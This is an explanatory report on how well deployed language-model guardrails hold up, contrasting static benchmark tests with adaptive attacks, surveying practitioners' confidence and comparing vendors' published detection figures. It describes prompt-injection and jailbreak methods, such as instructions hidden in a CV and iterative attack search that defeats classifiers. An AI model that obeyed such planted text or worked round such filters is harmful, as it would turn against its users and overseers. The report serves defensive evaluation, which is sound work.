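# Confidence in deployed language-model defenses and what adaptive attacks show

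## Guardrails, attackers and the two ways of testing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind software agents that read email or book travel, can produce text and take actions that their developers and users do not want. Companies that deploy these models add guardrails, which are checks that inspect or block the model's inputs, outputs or actions. One common kind is a classifier (or detector), a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Testers find out how well a guardrail works by attacking it. Some run a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand, while others let the attacker study the guardrail and keep revising the attack. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defense.

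Spotlighting is a defense that marks off parts of the model's input with delimiters, so that instructions hidden in an outside document are less likely to pass for the user's own. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested it on Meta SecAlign 70B, a model already trained to resist such hidden instructions. A stock attack from a public benchmark succeeded in 1% of the test scenarios. A search program that revised its attack after each result succeeded in 99%. It had up to 800 tries per scenario, and the median success took 37.

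The 1% is low mostly for reasons other than Spotlighting, since the stock attack succeeded against the same model only 5% of the time without the defense. With Spotlighting in place, 28% of the stock attacks and 99% of the adaptive ones succeeded on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0% and 47% on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the underlying model, but it was large on all of these models.

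### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. For example, a school's AI homework tutor might have instructions never to give finished answers, and a pupil might get them anyway by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The pupil's trick does little harm, but when the forbidden content is help with building a weapon or writing fraudulent emails, the harm falls on the public rather than the user.

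In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker plants instructions in text the model will process, turning the model against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If this works, the recruiter gets a false score and the other candidates are not judged fairly. If the model can also use tools, an injection can make it leak private data, delete files or send emails in the user's name.

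People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack and puts indirect prompt injection in a separate class. The distinction matters for testing because a defense against one can miss the other. A filter that screens users' messages for forbidden topics would not catch text in a CV that asks the model to recommend an interview, since that request involves no forbidden topic.

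### The path of a request

Suppose the recruiter's system can also send email, and the recruiter asks it to score forty CVs and invite the best five candidates.

An input filter first checks the request and the CVs before the model reads them. It can stop attacks that resemble ones its makers have seen. The crudest filter is a list of banned phrases, and David C warns against relying on one because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. A trained classifier generalizes better, but many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues read like dull office notices about company policy, and a classifier strict enough to flag those would also flag many genuine notices.

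Developers also train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests and to give its operator's instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction inside a document. This training stops many attacks but doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every one. David C contrasts attacks that put instructions in documents with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels. A language model receives both through the same channel and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent attacks that exploit this.

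If the model's output calls for an action, such as sending an email, ordinary program code has to carry it out, and that code can block it. This enforcement happens outside the model, so the limit holds whatever the model outputs. David C recommends, as one rule, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A system that has just read a stranger's CV would then have no more right to send mail from the recruiter's account than the stranger has. This rule would prevent the unauthorized email but not the inflated score, which involves no privileged action.

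An output filter then checks the model's text before the recruiter sees it, and typically replaces anything it flags with a standard refusal. It suits defense against jailbreaks, where the harm lies in the text. It may act too late to stop an injection if the email has already gone out.

Attackers usually need several tries, so failed tool calls in the logs may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it, although logs stop nothing while the request is running. OpenAI relies on this kind of detection at scale. In October 2025 its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the protections around the company's Atlas browser agent in a post that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Prompt injection*. He listed overlapping guardrails, a rapid-response system for blocking attack campaigns as they appear, and a mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Stuckey also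 called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Willison likes the credential-free mode but has little faith in the overlapping guardrails, because he expects a motivated attacker to find whatever gap is left.

### What the rates count

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. Leaving out which one is meant causes much confusion. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition in which people attacked defended models by hand. Against Spotlighting on one setting of GPT-5 Mini, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. But the success rate was 100% across 29 combinations of task, model and defense when the researchers counted each as broken if any competitor succeeded. The two figures are compatible. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.4% and *n* =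 500, this is about 87%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this calculation probably underestimates their chance of success.

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a guardrail flags. It and the attack success rate do not necessarily add up to 100%, because an attack can get past the guardrail and still fail against the model, and a guardrail that only writes to a log can flag an attack that goes on to succeed.

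The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail wrongly blocks. A detection rate means little without it, since a filter that blocks everything detects every attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives an example from image recognition, where two detectors could catch 70% of manipulated photographs only by rejecting 40% of the untouched ones.

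Testing a defense also requires a way to decide whether an attack succeeded. This is easy when the attack aims to make the model send an email it should not send. For harmful text, researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a defender could use the same judge as the output filter. The filter would then remove every answer the judge would call harmful before scoring, so the defense would be guaranteed a perfect score, even where the judge is wrong.

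### Static tests, adaptive tests and what the attacker may know

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and allows a rough comparison between products. But it measures only whether the guardrail stops those attacks, and the guardrail's developers may well have trained it on the same list or a very similar one.

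The usual definition of an adaptive attack comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The attacker designs the attack after the defender has fully specified the defense, uses knowledge of that defense, and is limited only by the threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources and of what the attacker can observe. If the defender then patches the defense, the tester has to start again against the patched version. An attacker targeting a language model typically proposes several candidate attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, revises the best ones and repeats the process. A person can do this by hand, or another language model can do it. Running a well-known attack algorithm without modifying it does not qualify, even if it makes thousands of tries, because nobody has fitted it to the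 defense.

One working attack shows that a defense can fail, but no number of failed attacks, under any test design, rules out a better one. A low success rate in an adaptive test is therefore only as informative as the effort put into the attacks. Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each input by the best attack against it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the test images, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

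Threat models for language models generally grant one of three levels of access. An attacker with full, or white-box, access has the model's internal parameters and can compute exactly how a change to the input would change the output. At the middle level, the attacker can send any input and sees both the output and scores, such as a detector's confidence that a message is malicious. The attacker can then tell from a falling score that a revision helped, even if the message is still blocked. With output-only access, the attacker sees just the final text or a bare verdict, much as an ordinary customer would.

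Knowing how a defense is designed is different from having access to it. Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against an attacker who did not know it existed, one who knew its type and training method but did not have the trained detector, and one who also had the trained detector. The second attacker can still often succeed by training a substitute detector, finding inputs that fool it, and using them against the real one, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

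Security engineers generally agree that a tester should assume the attacker knows everything about a system except its keys. The Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883, the second of which says that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, which is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone and everything else should count as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Every secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should have few of them and be able to replace them easily. Keys can be changed quickly, but a design can't be made secret again once it has leaked.

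The principle is rather harsh when applied to guardrails, because a classifier has nothing that corresponds neatly to a key. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the model's parameters, but they think any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

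A company running a live service might fairly object to that last convention. It can ban an account after a few suspicious requests, which cuts the attack budget (the attempts, time or money an attacker can use), and a laboratory test with unlimited queries leaves this out. The researchers would reply that they are measuring the strength of the defense itself, and that a few days of rented computing is not much of an obstacle. Both points seem right insofar as they answer different questions. A test under Kerckhoffs's assumption estimates how well the defense holds up against a capable attacker who has studied it, but not how many such attackers there are.

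### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had much the same experience a few years earlier with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "dog". An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually make one using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the classifier's error. They shift the pixels in the direction that raises the error, trim the total change back to an agreed limit, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

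By 2017 defenders had largely given up on classifying adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors and defeated all of them. One, built for handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. When they ran the same attack algorithm against the classifier and detector together, the attack succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion to the images. Some of the detectors made attacks slightly harder, mostly on simple images.

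Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, using steps with no usable slope, randomness, or computations so deep that the signal vanished or exploded. The adversarial pictures still existed, but the usual method could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations, and averaged over many random draws where the defense was random. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. One randomized defense had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under its designers' own strongest attack. The designers had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the accuracy to zero.

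The designers' claims for the other two defenses held up. The stronger defense used adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating new attacks against the classifier during training and teaches it to resist them. Its accuracy under attack was a modest 47%.

These results changed what researchers expected of each other. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested adaptively by their own designers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and calls adaptive attacks the "de facto standard". Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented thirteen recent defenses without new techniques, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the designers had borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defense without reworking it for their own, or had given the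 attack a target that was a poor proxy for success. Almost all of the designers accepted the results. This is probably the most useful part of the history for anyone reading a claim about a guardrail today, because an evaluation described as "adaptive" may still be weak, and the reader has to ask how hard the testers tried.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own attack. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with an agent built on a language model. Using models from early 2025, they found that the agent broke 75% of defenses written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones.

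The standard did not carry over to language models. Nasr and colleagues judge the testing of language-model defenses to be worse than image researchers' practice a decade earlier, with most designers relying on fixed lists of attacks or generic attack algorithms. This is partly because the problem got harder. With images, as Rando and colleagues describe it, the attacker could change each pixel by at most a set amount, success meant a wrong label, and a program that needed little computation could find the worst case better than any person. Even that narrow problem remains largely unsolved. With language models, the attacker can write anything, success is partly a matter of opinion, and skilled people still outperformed automated attacks in 2025. Designers therefore cannot simply download a serious adaptive test, while lists of old attacks are readily available.

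## What surveys and interviews say about practitioners' confidence

Surveys from 2026 give only limited evidence that people who rely on guardrails trust them too much, even though static tests tend to make guardrails look better than they are. Most people who manage AI systems at work don't say that the risks are under control. Their executives are more confident, but most of them don't say so either. Hardly any of the surveys include questions about a particular guardrail.

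"Confidence in AI security" can refer to several beliefs. Suppose the recruiter's company, which uses a model to score CVs, has a head of security. She might trust the input filter to catch instructions hidden in a CV. She might believe that the company has its use of AI under control, which also depends on what staff paste into chatbots and which accounts the software can use. Or she might expect her team to notice and contain an attack that got past the filter. She could easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, if the system can't send email without a person's approval, she might have little faith in the filter but not worry much about the consequences of an attack.

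### Whether the organization has AI under control

The cybersecurity vendor Heimdal (2026) surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the United Kingdom and the United States. In the US, 29% of executives (vice presidents and above) said their organization had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage that risk. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. Heimdal reports that both differences are statistically significant.

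The survey is much better evidence that executives and practitioners disagree than that either group is complacent, since about seven in ten US executives did not say the risk was under control. Adam Pilton, an adviser at Heimdal, says the executives are more confident than the evidence supports, but the survey didn't independently measure how secure the organizations are, so it can't settle who is right. Practitioners may know about failures that executives never hear about. They may also see the faults in their own area more clearly than the protections elsewhere.

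SANS (2026), a security training organization, found a similar split on a more factual question. Half of the leaders in its survey believed their organization had a formal AI governance program, but practitioners disagreed. If nobody on the staff can identify the program, the leaders are probably wrong for security purposes.

"AI risk" in Heimdal's survey covers much more than attacks on a model. ChatGPT was running in about 70% of respondents' IT environments, and data leakage was a prominent concern. An executive who says the risk is under control may be thinking about employees uploading confidential documents to a chatbot and have no view on whether a stranger could jailbreak the company's customer-service bot.

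In an April to May 2026 survey by the research and advisory firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search, 113 chief information security officers (CISOs) rated their current AI risk out of 10. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports an average rating of 3.7 among those with mature AI security programs and 7.8 among those with immature programs.

Stronger programs may well reduce risk, but the CISOs supplied all of the information, and an optimistic CISO is likely to describe both the program and the risk favorably. Adversarial testing would be one way to check, but IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 71% of the organizations had not yet conducted it on their AI systems, and 37% said it was not currently a priority. Most of the 29% that had tested may be organizations with mature programs,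 in which case the low risk ratings for those programs are better supported.

IANS probably ran one survey and published two reports on it. Lagonsin attributes the 29% to an earlier benchmark study, which makes it look like a second survey, but IANS gives the matching 71% for the same number of CISOs, 113, and describes its later report as a deeper look at the benchmark data. Even if those CISOs were a random sample, the 29% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

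IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports a score of 4.9 out of 10, labeled a "security team AI effectiveness rating". The score may reflect how well CISOs think their teams protect AI, or how well the teams use AI in their own work, which the survey also asked about. It is too ambiguous to count as evidence of confidence or the lack of it.

Heimdal found that teams with a clearer view of how their colleagues used AI were more worried, which complicates the idea that organizations become more confident as they get better at securing it. Among UK teams with full visibility, 56% named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with none. This doesn't quite contradict IANS, because a company can see a problem without having controls against it. It could install a monitoring tool, discover that half the sales department uses an unapproved chatbot, and reasonably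 become more worried before it does anything about it.

The investment firm Georgian and the research company NewtonX surveyed 252 technical decision makers in March and April 2026. In Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026), 55% said AI adoption had outpaced their security capabilities. The figure was 67% among "Runners", the companies furthest along with AI, and Georgian concludes that these companies are the most aware of the problem. But 65% of "Crawlers", the least advanced companies, said the same, perhaps for different reasons. The figures for the two tiers in between were 45% and 52%.

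### Whether the organization could respond

The largest survey, by the consulting firm PwC, asked 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries about preparedness. *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 52% called adversarial AI attacks their biggest gap, and describes attacks on AI systems as the area that security leaders feel least able to address.

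The leaders are not very confident on this question either, but their answer is little evidence of what they think of their guardrails. A leader might name this gap because the filters seem hopeless, or might trust the filters but name it because nobody has rehearsed what to do if they fail.

One reason to take the worry seriously is that many organizations have not decided who is in charge of AI risk, and someone needs the authority to switch off an agent that starts sending out customer records. Among PwC's respondents, 29% placed responsibility for AI risk with the technology function, 26% with a dedicated AI leader or team and 17% with the security function. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable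 for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organizations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the job with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organization had not yet settled the matter.

IANS also asked its CISOs how confident they were about managing AI risk over the next 24 months. This comes closer to confidence in the organization's ability to cope than to confidence in any product it has installed. Lagonsin reports large differences between the optimists and the pessimists:

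| | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| The company has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

The IANS (2026) press release attributes confidence in AI to organizational readiness, "not more controls". A survey taken at one moment can't show that readiness causes confidence, and CISOs who feel well treated by their employers might be more optimistic about everything. Their optimism may still be reasonable, since a fully staffed team with its own budget can investigate more alerts and replace a failed tool faster. But staffing and budget don't affect whether an attacker can get past the filter.

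IANS's research director, Nick Kakolowski, was surprised that CISOs' view of today's risk had little bearing on their confidence about the future. This makes more sense if CISOs expect to replace their current tools. Jake Williams, who advises IANS's clients, expects the right tool in 18 months to look unlike anything now on sale.

### What people have installed

The surveys that cover guardrails at all mostly measure which ones an organization has, not whether anyone trusts them. In IANS's sample, 19% had defenses against prompt injection, 15% had output filtering or similar guardrails on responses, and 31% logged and monitored prompts. The consulting firm BCG likewise found that fewer than 20% of its respondents had adopted prompt-injection detection. That figure probably comes from BCG's March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs, conducted with the expert network GLG, so two separate samples roughly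 agree.

About four in five of these organizations have no dedicated injection detector, so they cannot be overconfident in one, but many still depend on guardrails that someone else built. Zeltser and Yu's respondents most often secured AI with the general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud providers' products, controls built in-house, and, last, specialized AI security products.

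An existing web filter can keep staff off an unapproved chatbot, and ordinary access controls can stop an agent from opening the payroll database, but neither can detect whether a sentence in a CV is an instruction to the model. Zeltser reports that dedicated controls were least common for the software connecting an agent's model to its tools, the prompts and documents it processes, and the credentials it acts with. When he and Yu asked what worried people most, respondents most often named the last two, so they seem to know roughly where they are exposed.

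Georgian's respondents reported far more protection, with only 6% having no guardrails. This is largely because Georgian uses the word more broadly:

| Guardrail in place | Share of Georgian's respondents |
|---|---|
| A person must approve certain actions | 75% |
| Sandboxed environments | 56% |
| Constraints based on roles | 48% |
| Monitoring and audit logs | 46% |
| Lists of permitted actions | 40% |
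| Policies enforced by program code | 29% |

Several of these enforce restrictions outside the model. A sandbox, for example, confines a program to an isolated environment, and it works as long as the isolation holds. It doesn't depend on a classifier recognizing malicious text, so the attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran against classifiers don't show that trust in it is misplaced. Human approval is harder to judge, because it works if the person reads each request carefully but much less well if they have already approved two hundred harmless ones that morning.

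### How much prompt injection worries people

The best evidence for complacency is a survey of 209 security professionals that the technical publisher O'Reilly ran in September 2026. Only 11% of them worried about prompt injection, while 49% worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools and 49% about staff trusting unchecked AI output (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*).

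Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks the 11% is too low. He points to research in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text meant to fool an AI system. At that rate, a recruiter who scores forty résumés has about a one in three chance of receiving at least one with such text.

In Georgian's survey, however, 28% named prompt injection as their greatest concern about AI agents, second to agents with excessive permissions, at 32%. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so their results don't necessarily conflict. O'Reilly's respondents could choose several worries, including everyday ones such as careless colleagues, while Georgian's had to pick one from a list of threats to agents. Georgian also surveyed people who make technical decisions at software companies, who are more likely to be building agents themselves. Of its respondents, 14% said their organization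 had experienced a prompt injection or jailbreak in the past year, a figure that includes only attacks somebody noticed.

A low level of worry doesn't imply trust in guardrails, either. Some of O'Reilly's respondents may think injections are rare, or may work at companies whose models can't do much harm. The CISOs who told IANS that adversarial testing was not a priority may mostly buy finished products and regard testing as the seller's job.

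### Interviews with developers and testers

Interviews show more of practitioners' reasoning than surveys do, but they cover far fewer people. This research began before ChatGPT, when "AI security" mostly meant protecting classifiers and similar models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of the older studies. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organizations for a 2020 paper and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In 2021, Bieringer and colleagues found that some practitioners at small companies took attacks on models seriously, while others had not heard of them or were not concerned. Many also had trouble separating these attacks from ordinary security problems. Today's surveys similarly group leaked documents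 and manipulated models together as AI risk.

Kakkad and colleagues' own survey of professionals is too small to change this picture much. They recruited 12 people, partly through posters at a 2023 conference, and tested whether people's backgrounds were related to their concern about attacks on machine learning. They found a relationship for education and work experience in security (*p* = 0.017 and 0.035), but not for a background in machine learning (*p* = 0.101 and 0.056). A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none exists, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. However, the study included six such tests, and a standard correction for that lowers the threshold to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The study is therefore weak evidence that security training makes people more wary of attacks, though the idea is plausible.

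Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China, only one of whom had a background in security or privacy. They excluded people who built agents as company employees. One developer brought up prompt injection on their own. Eight knew that users could attack an agent with crafted text, some from experience. One had watched a viewer's comment take over a digital presenter on a livestream and make it meow. Eleven were unfamiliar with some other attacks, such as reverse engineering a model, even after the interviewers described them.

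These developers worried more about wrong answers and about harmful content reaching children. Nine said they had put off security and privacy work, often because the product was still small, and ten assigned part of the responsibility to platforms or users. One assumed that services from major platforms were secure by default, and 21 rarely read formal documentation, such as the privacy policy, before building on a service. This is the clearest case of unexamined trust in any of the studies, though the trust was in a provider's reputation more than in any guardrail.

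Some of the developers may be safer than they realize. Ten had restricted their agents to fixed workflows because the models were unreliable. Stopping attackers does not seem to have been a motive, but a fixed workflow also limits what a successful injection can make an agent do.

The people who build tests for guardrails are more skeptical, at least about whether a test can cover everything. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Twenty described the work as searching an enormous space of possible inputs, which one said "you will never be able to" traverse. The interviewees judged a dataset by its coverage and diversity as well as its attack success rate.

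Even so, 19 of the 22 worked on attacks that consist of a single message. Real attackers can hold a conversation and use each refusal to plan the next message. Ten of the interviewees also reused existing datasets without revising them. So a company that relies on a high score against such a dataset may trust the dataset more than its creators do, although none of the surveys includes a direct question to companies about this.

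### Who pays for the surveys and who answers them

Most of the surveys come from organizations with something to sell. Heimdal announced its results in a paid press release. Pentera, which sells security validation, surveyed 300 US security leaders for its *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), a report on where security validation is breaking down. Darktrace, which sells AI for cyber defense, reports in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 96% of respondents agree that AI significantly improves the speed and efficiency of their work.

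These commercial interests differ, so readers can't correct for them by assuming that every survey exaggerates the worry. A company that sells testing benefits if customers feel exposed, while a company that sells AI tools for defenders also benefits if existing users seem happy. Such interests influence which questions a company asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though they don't make the results false.

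Steve Martano of Artico Search argues that the IANS survey avoids this problem because it records the views of CISOs, not vendors. That is an advantage, but IANS advises CISOs and Artico recruits security executives, so the finding that confidence depends on budgets, staffing and leadership suits both firms. Zeltser and Yu also have an interest, since they use the report to direct readers to their own framework for choosing AI defenses. However, they have published their questions and data, so anyone can check the results.

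Self-selection is probably as large a problem as sponsorship. Security professionals who volunteer for a survey about AI security are likely more interested in the subject than their peers. If so, the true share of organizations with injection detection may be lower than 19%. The effect on reported worry is harder to guess, since people might volunteer because they are anxious or because they have a good program to describe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may be more engaged than typical independent developers, which would make the low awareness they found more troubling.

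Surveys and interviews include almost no one who attacks deployed systems on a company's behalf, though these are the most important people to hear from. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 practitioners from industry, and three agreed to take part. Fifteen of their 22 interviewees were PhD students. Companies often keep their red teaming confidential, so the people best placed to judge how much a particular guardrail deserves trust may not be free to speak.

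None of these surveys or interview studies compares people's confidence in a particular defense with the results of attacking it. Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask a deploying team what share of attack goals an adaptive attacker would achieve within, say, 500 attempts, then run the attack and compare. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the 7% of practitioners or the 29% of executives in Heimdal's survey are closer to the truth, or whether a CISO who rates the risk at 3.7 is well informed or lucky. The surveys show that many organizations are deploying AI while doubting their own security, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for weak defenses.

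## The benchmark figures that vendors and deploying teams rely on

Organizations that use third-party guardrails depend largely on what the makers publish. Meta is unusual in publishing an attack detection rate, a false positive rate and some description of the test. Product documentation from Google, Microsoft and Amazon gives no detection rate for jailbreaks or prompt injections, while the security company CrowdStrike advertises 99%. As far as the published descriptions show, none of these figures comes from a test in which the attacker could adapt.

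### What the makers publish

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small classifiers that developers can download and run themselves. Meta's model card for both, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, reports that the larger one caught 97.5% of English-language jailbreaks at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, while the smaller one caught 88.7%. Meta built the benchmark from datasets it had not used in training. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, also advises evaluators to hold out whole datasets. But Meta's benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check how varied or difficult the attacks were.

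A classifier with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a particular threshold. AUC, a common summary of a classifier's performance, measures how well its scores separate attacks from harmless text across all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987, close to its successor's 0.998, but it caught only 21.2% of attacks when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless text.

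Meta also tested Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads. At a threshold that reduced agents' usefulness by 3%, the larger classifier prevented 81.2% of attacks. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a smaller effect for the same classifier on the same benchmark. Attack success fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, a 57% reduction, with minimal loss of usefulness, so the two results probably reflect different thresholds. A buyer could therefore see figures of 97.5%, 81.2% and 57% for the same product, all of which could be correct.

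*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines Prompt Guard 2 with two other guardrails in a system that Meta uses in production. AlignmentCheck uses a second language model to read the agent's reasoning and stop the agent if it drifts from what the user asked for. CodeShield scans the code an agent writes for insecure patterns. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the full system cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. This is a large improvement, since the system stopped about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It didn't catch 98.3% of all attacks, because more than four in five failed with no guardrail.

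Google's filter, Model Armor, has three settings. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes their false positive risk as "very low", "moderate" and "high" but gives no numbers. Eight entries in the *Model Armor release notes* from January to October 2026 announce fewer false positives, though some cover the same upgrade reaching new regions, and none gives a rate before or after.

Microsoft's documentation for its filter, Prompt Shields, lists the kinds of attack it recognizes but gives no detection rates. Microsoft's marketing piece *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* promises "an unparalleled level of protection" and fewer false positives, also without figures. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the wider Azure AI Content Safety service says that no estimate of accuracy applies to every use and tells customers to measure error rates on their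 own data. The note concerns filters for hateful, violent and similar content, but its reasoning applies equally to filters that detect attacks.

Amazon publishes two easily misread percentages for Bedrock Guardrails, neither of which is a detection rate for prompt attacks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for a check that a model's answers are factually correct. It also says the product helps customers block up to 88% of harmful text and images. An AWS announcement calls the 88% "accuracy", which is a different measure because it also depends on how a filter treats harmless content.

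CrowdStrike advertises "99% detection efficacy of prompt attacks" for Falcon AIDR but gives no false positive rate beside that figure. AI Tools Atlas, a product directory and so a fairly weak source, attributes the figure to CrowdStrike's internal benchmarks and words it as "up to 99%". CrowdStrike's *AIDR* also cites the more than 200 attack techniques the company tracks, which suggests a broad collection of known attacks but doesn't show how well the product handles new ones.

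| Product | Published result against attacks | Test set | False positive rate | Limits the maker acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 97.5% caught | Private, separate from training data | 1% | Attackers may adapt; some attacks are specific to an application |
| LlamaFirewall | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.7% | AgentDojo | 2.5% for AlignmentCheck, on a private test | AlignmentCheck is experimental |
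| Google Model Armor | None | None | In words only | Checks each message alone; doesn't decode encoded text |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | None | None | None | Some injections may get through |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | None for prompt attacks | None | None | Some uses require developers to tag user input |
| CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR | 99% caught | Internal | None beside the headline | None beside the headline |

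### The argument from benchmarks

The makers don't set out the whole case for relying on a guardrail in one place, but the usual argument runs roughly like this:

1. The guardrail detects nearly all known attacks.
2. It rarely flags harmless inputs.
3. It is one of several layers, and an attack has to get past all of them.
4. The layers together cover the OWASP list, a standard list of security risks for language-model applications.
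5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

Meta makes a more modest case in *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the filter's first version. It argues that the filter is typically worth deploying because less motivated attackers fall back on common techniques, and because an attack has to beat both the filter and the model behind it. This seems right, but a worthwhile filter can still leave far too much risk.

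### Known attacks

Meta says Prompt Guard 2 detects "explicit, known attack patterns" and labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped that label because it proved too broad to be useful.

The filter should therefore catch a line in a CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions, but it may well miss a false note about the company's interview policy, because the note doesn't openly override anything. Meta recommends training the classifier further on examples from the application. This would probably help, but the 97.5% figure would no longer describe the classifier in use.

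The first premise is plausible for attacks copied from public lists, and many attackers do copy. It doesn't extend to someone who writes a new attack for the filter in question, as Nasr and colleagues did with filters of this kind. Sobolik and George, who write for the monitoring company Datadog, similarly concede in *LLM guardrails* that sophisticated attackers can often work out how static filters behave and get around them. They recommend adding a trained classifier such as Prompt Guard 2, but its developer, Meta, warns that attackers may tailor their attacks to it.

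### False alarms

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It raises about 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the filter blocks everything it flags, nearly 10,000 legitimate requests fail. If a person instead reviews each alarm for two minutes, the reviews take about 337 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work.

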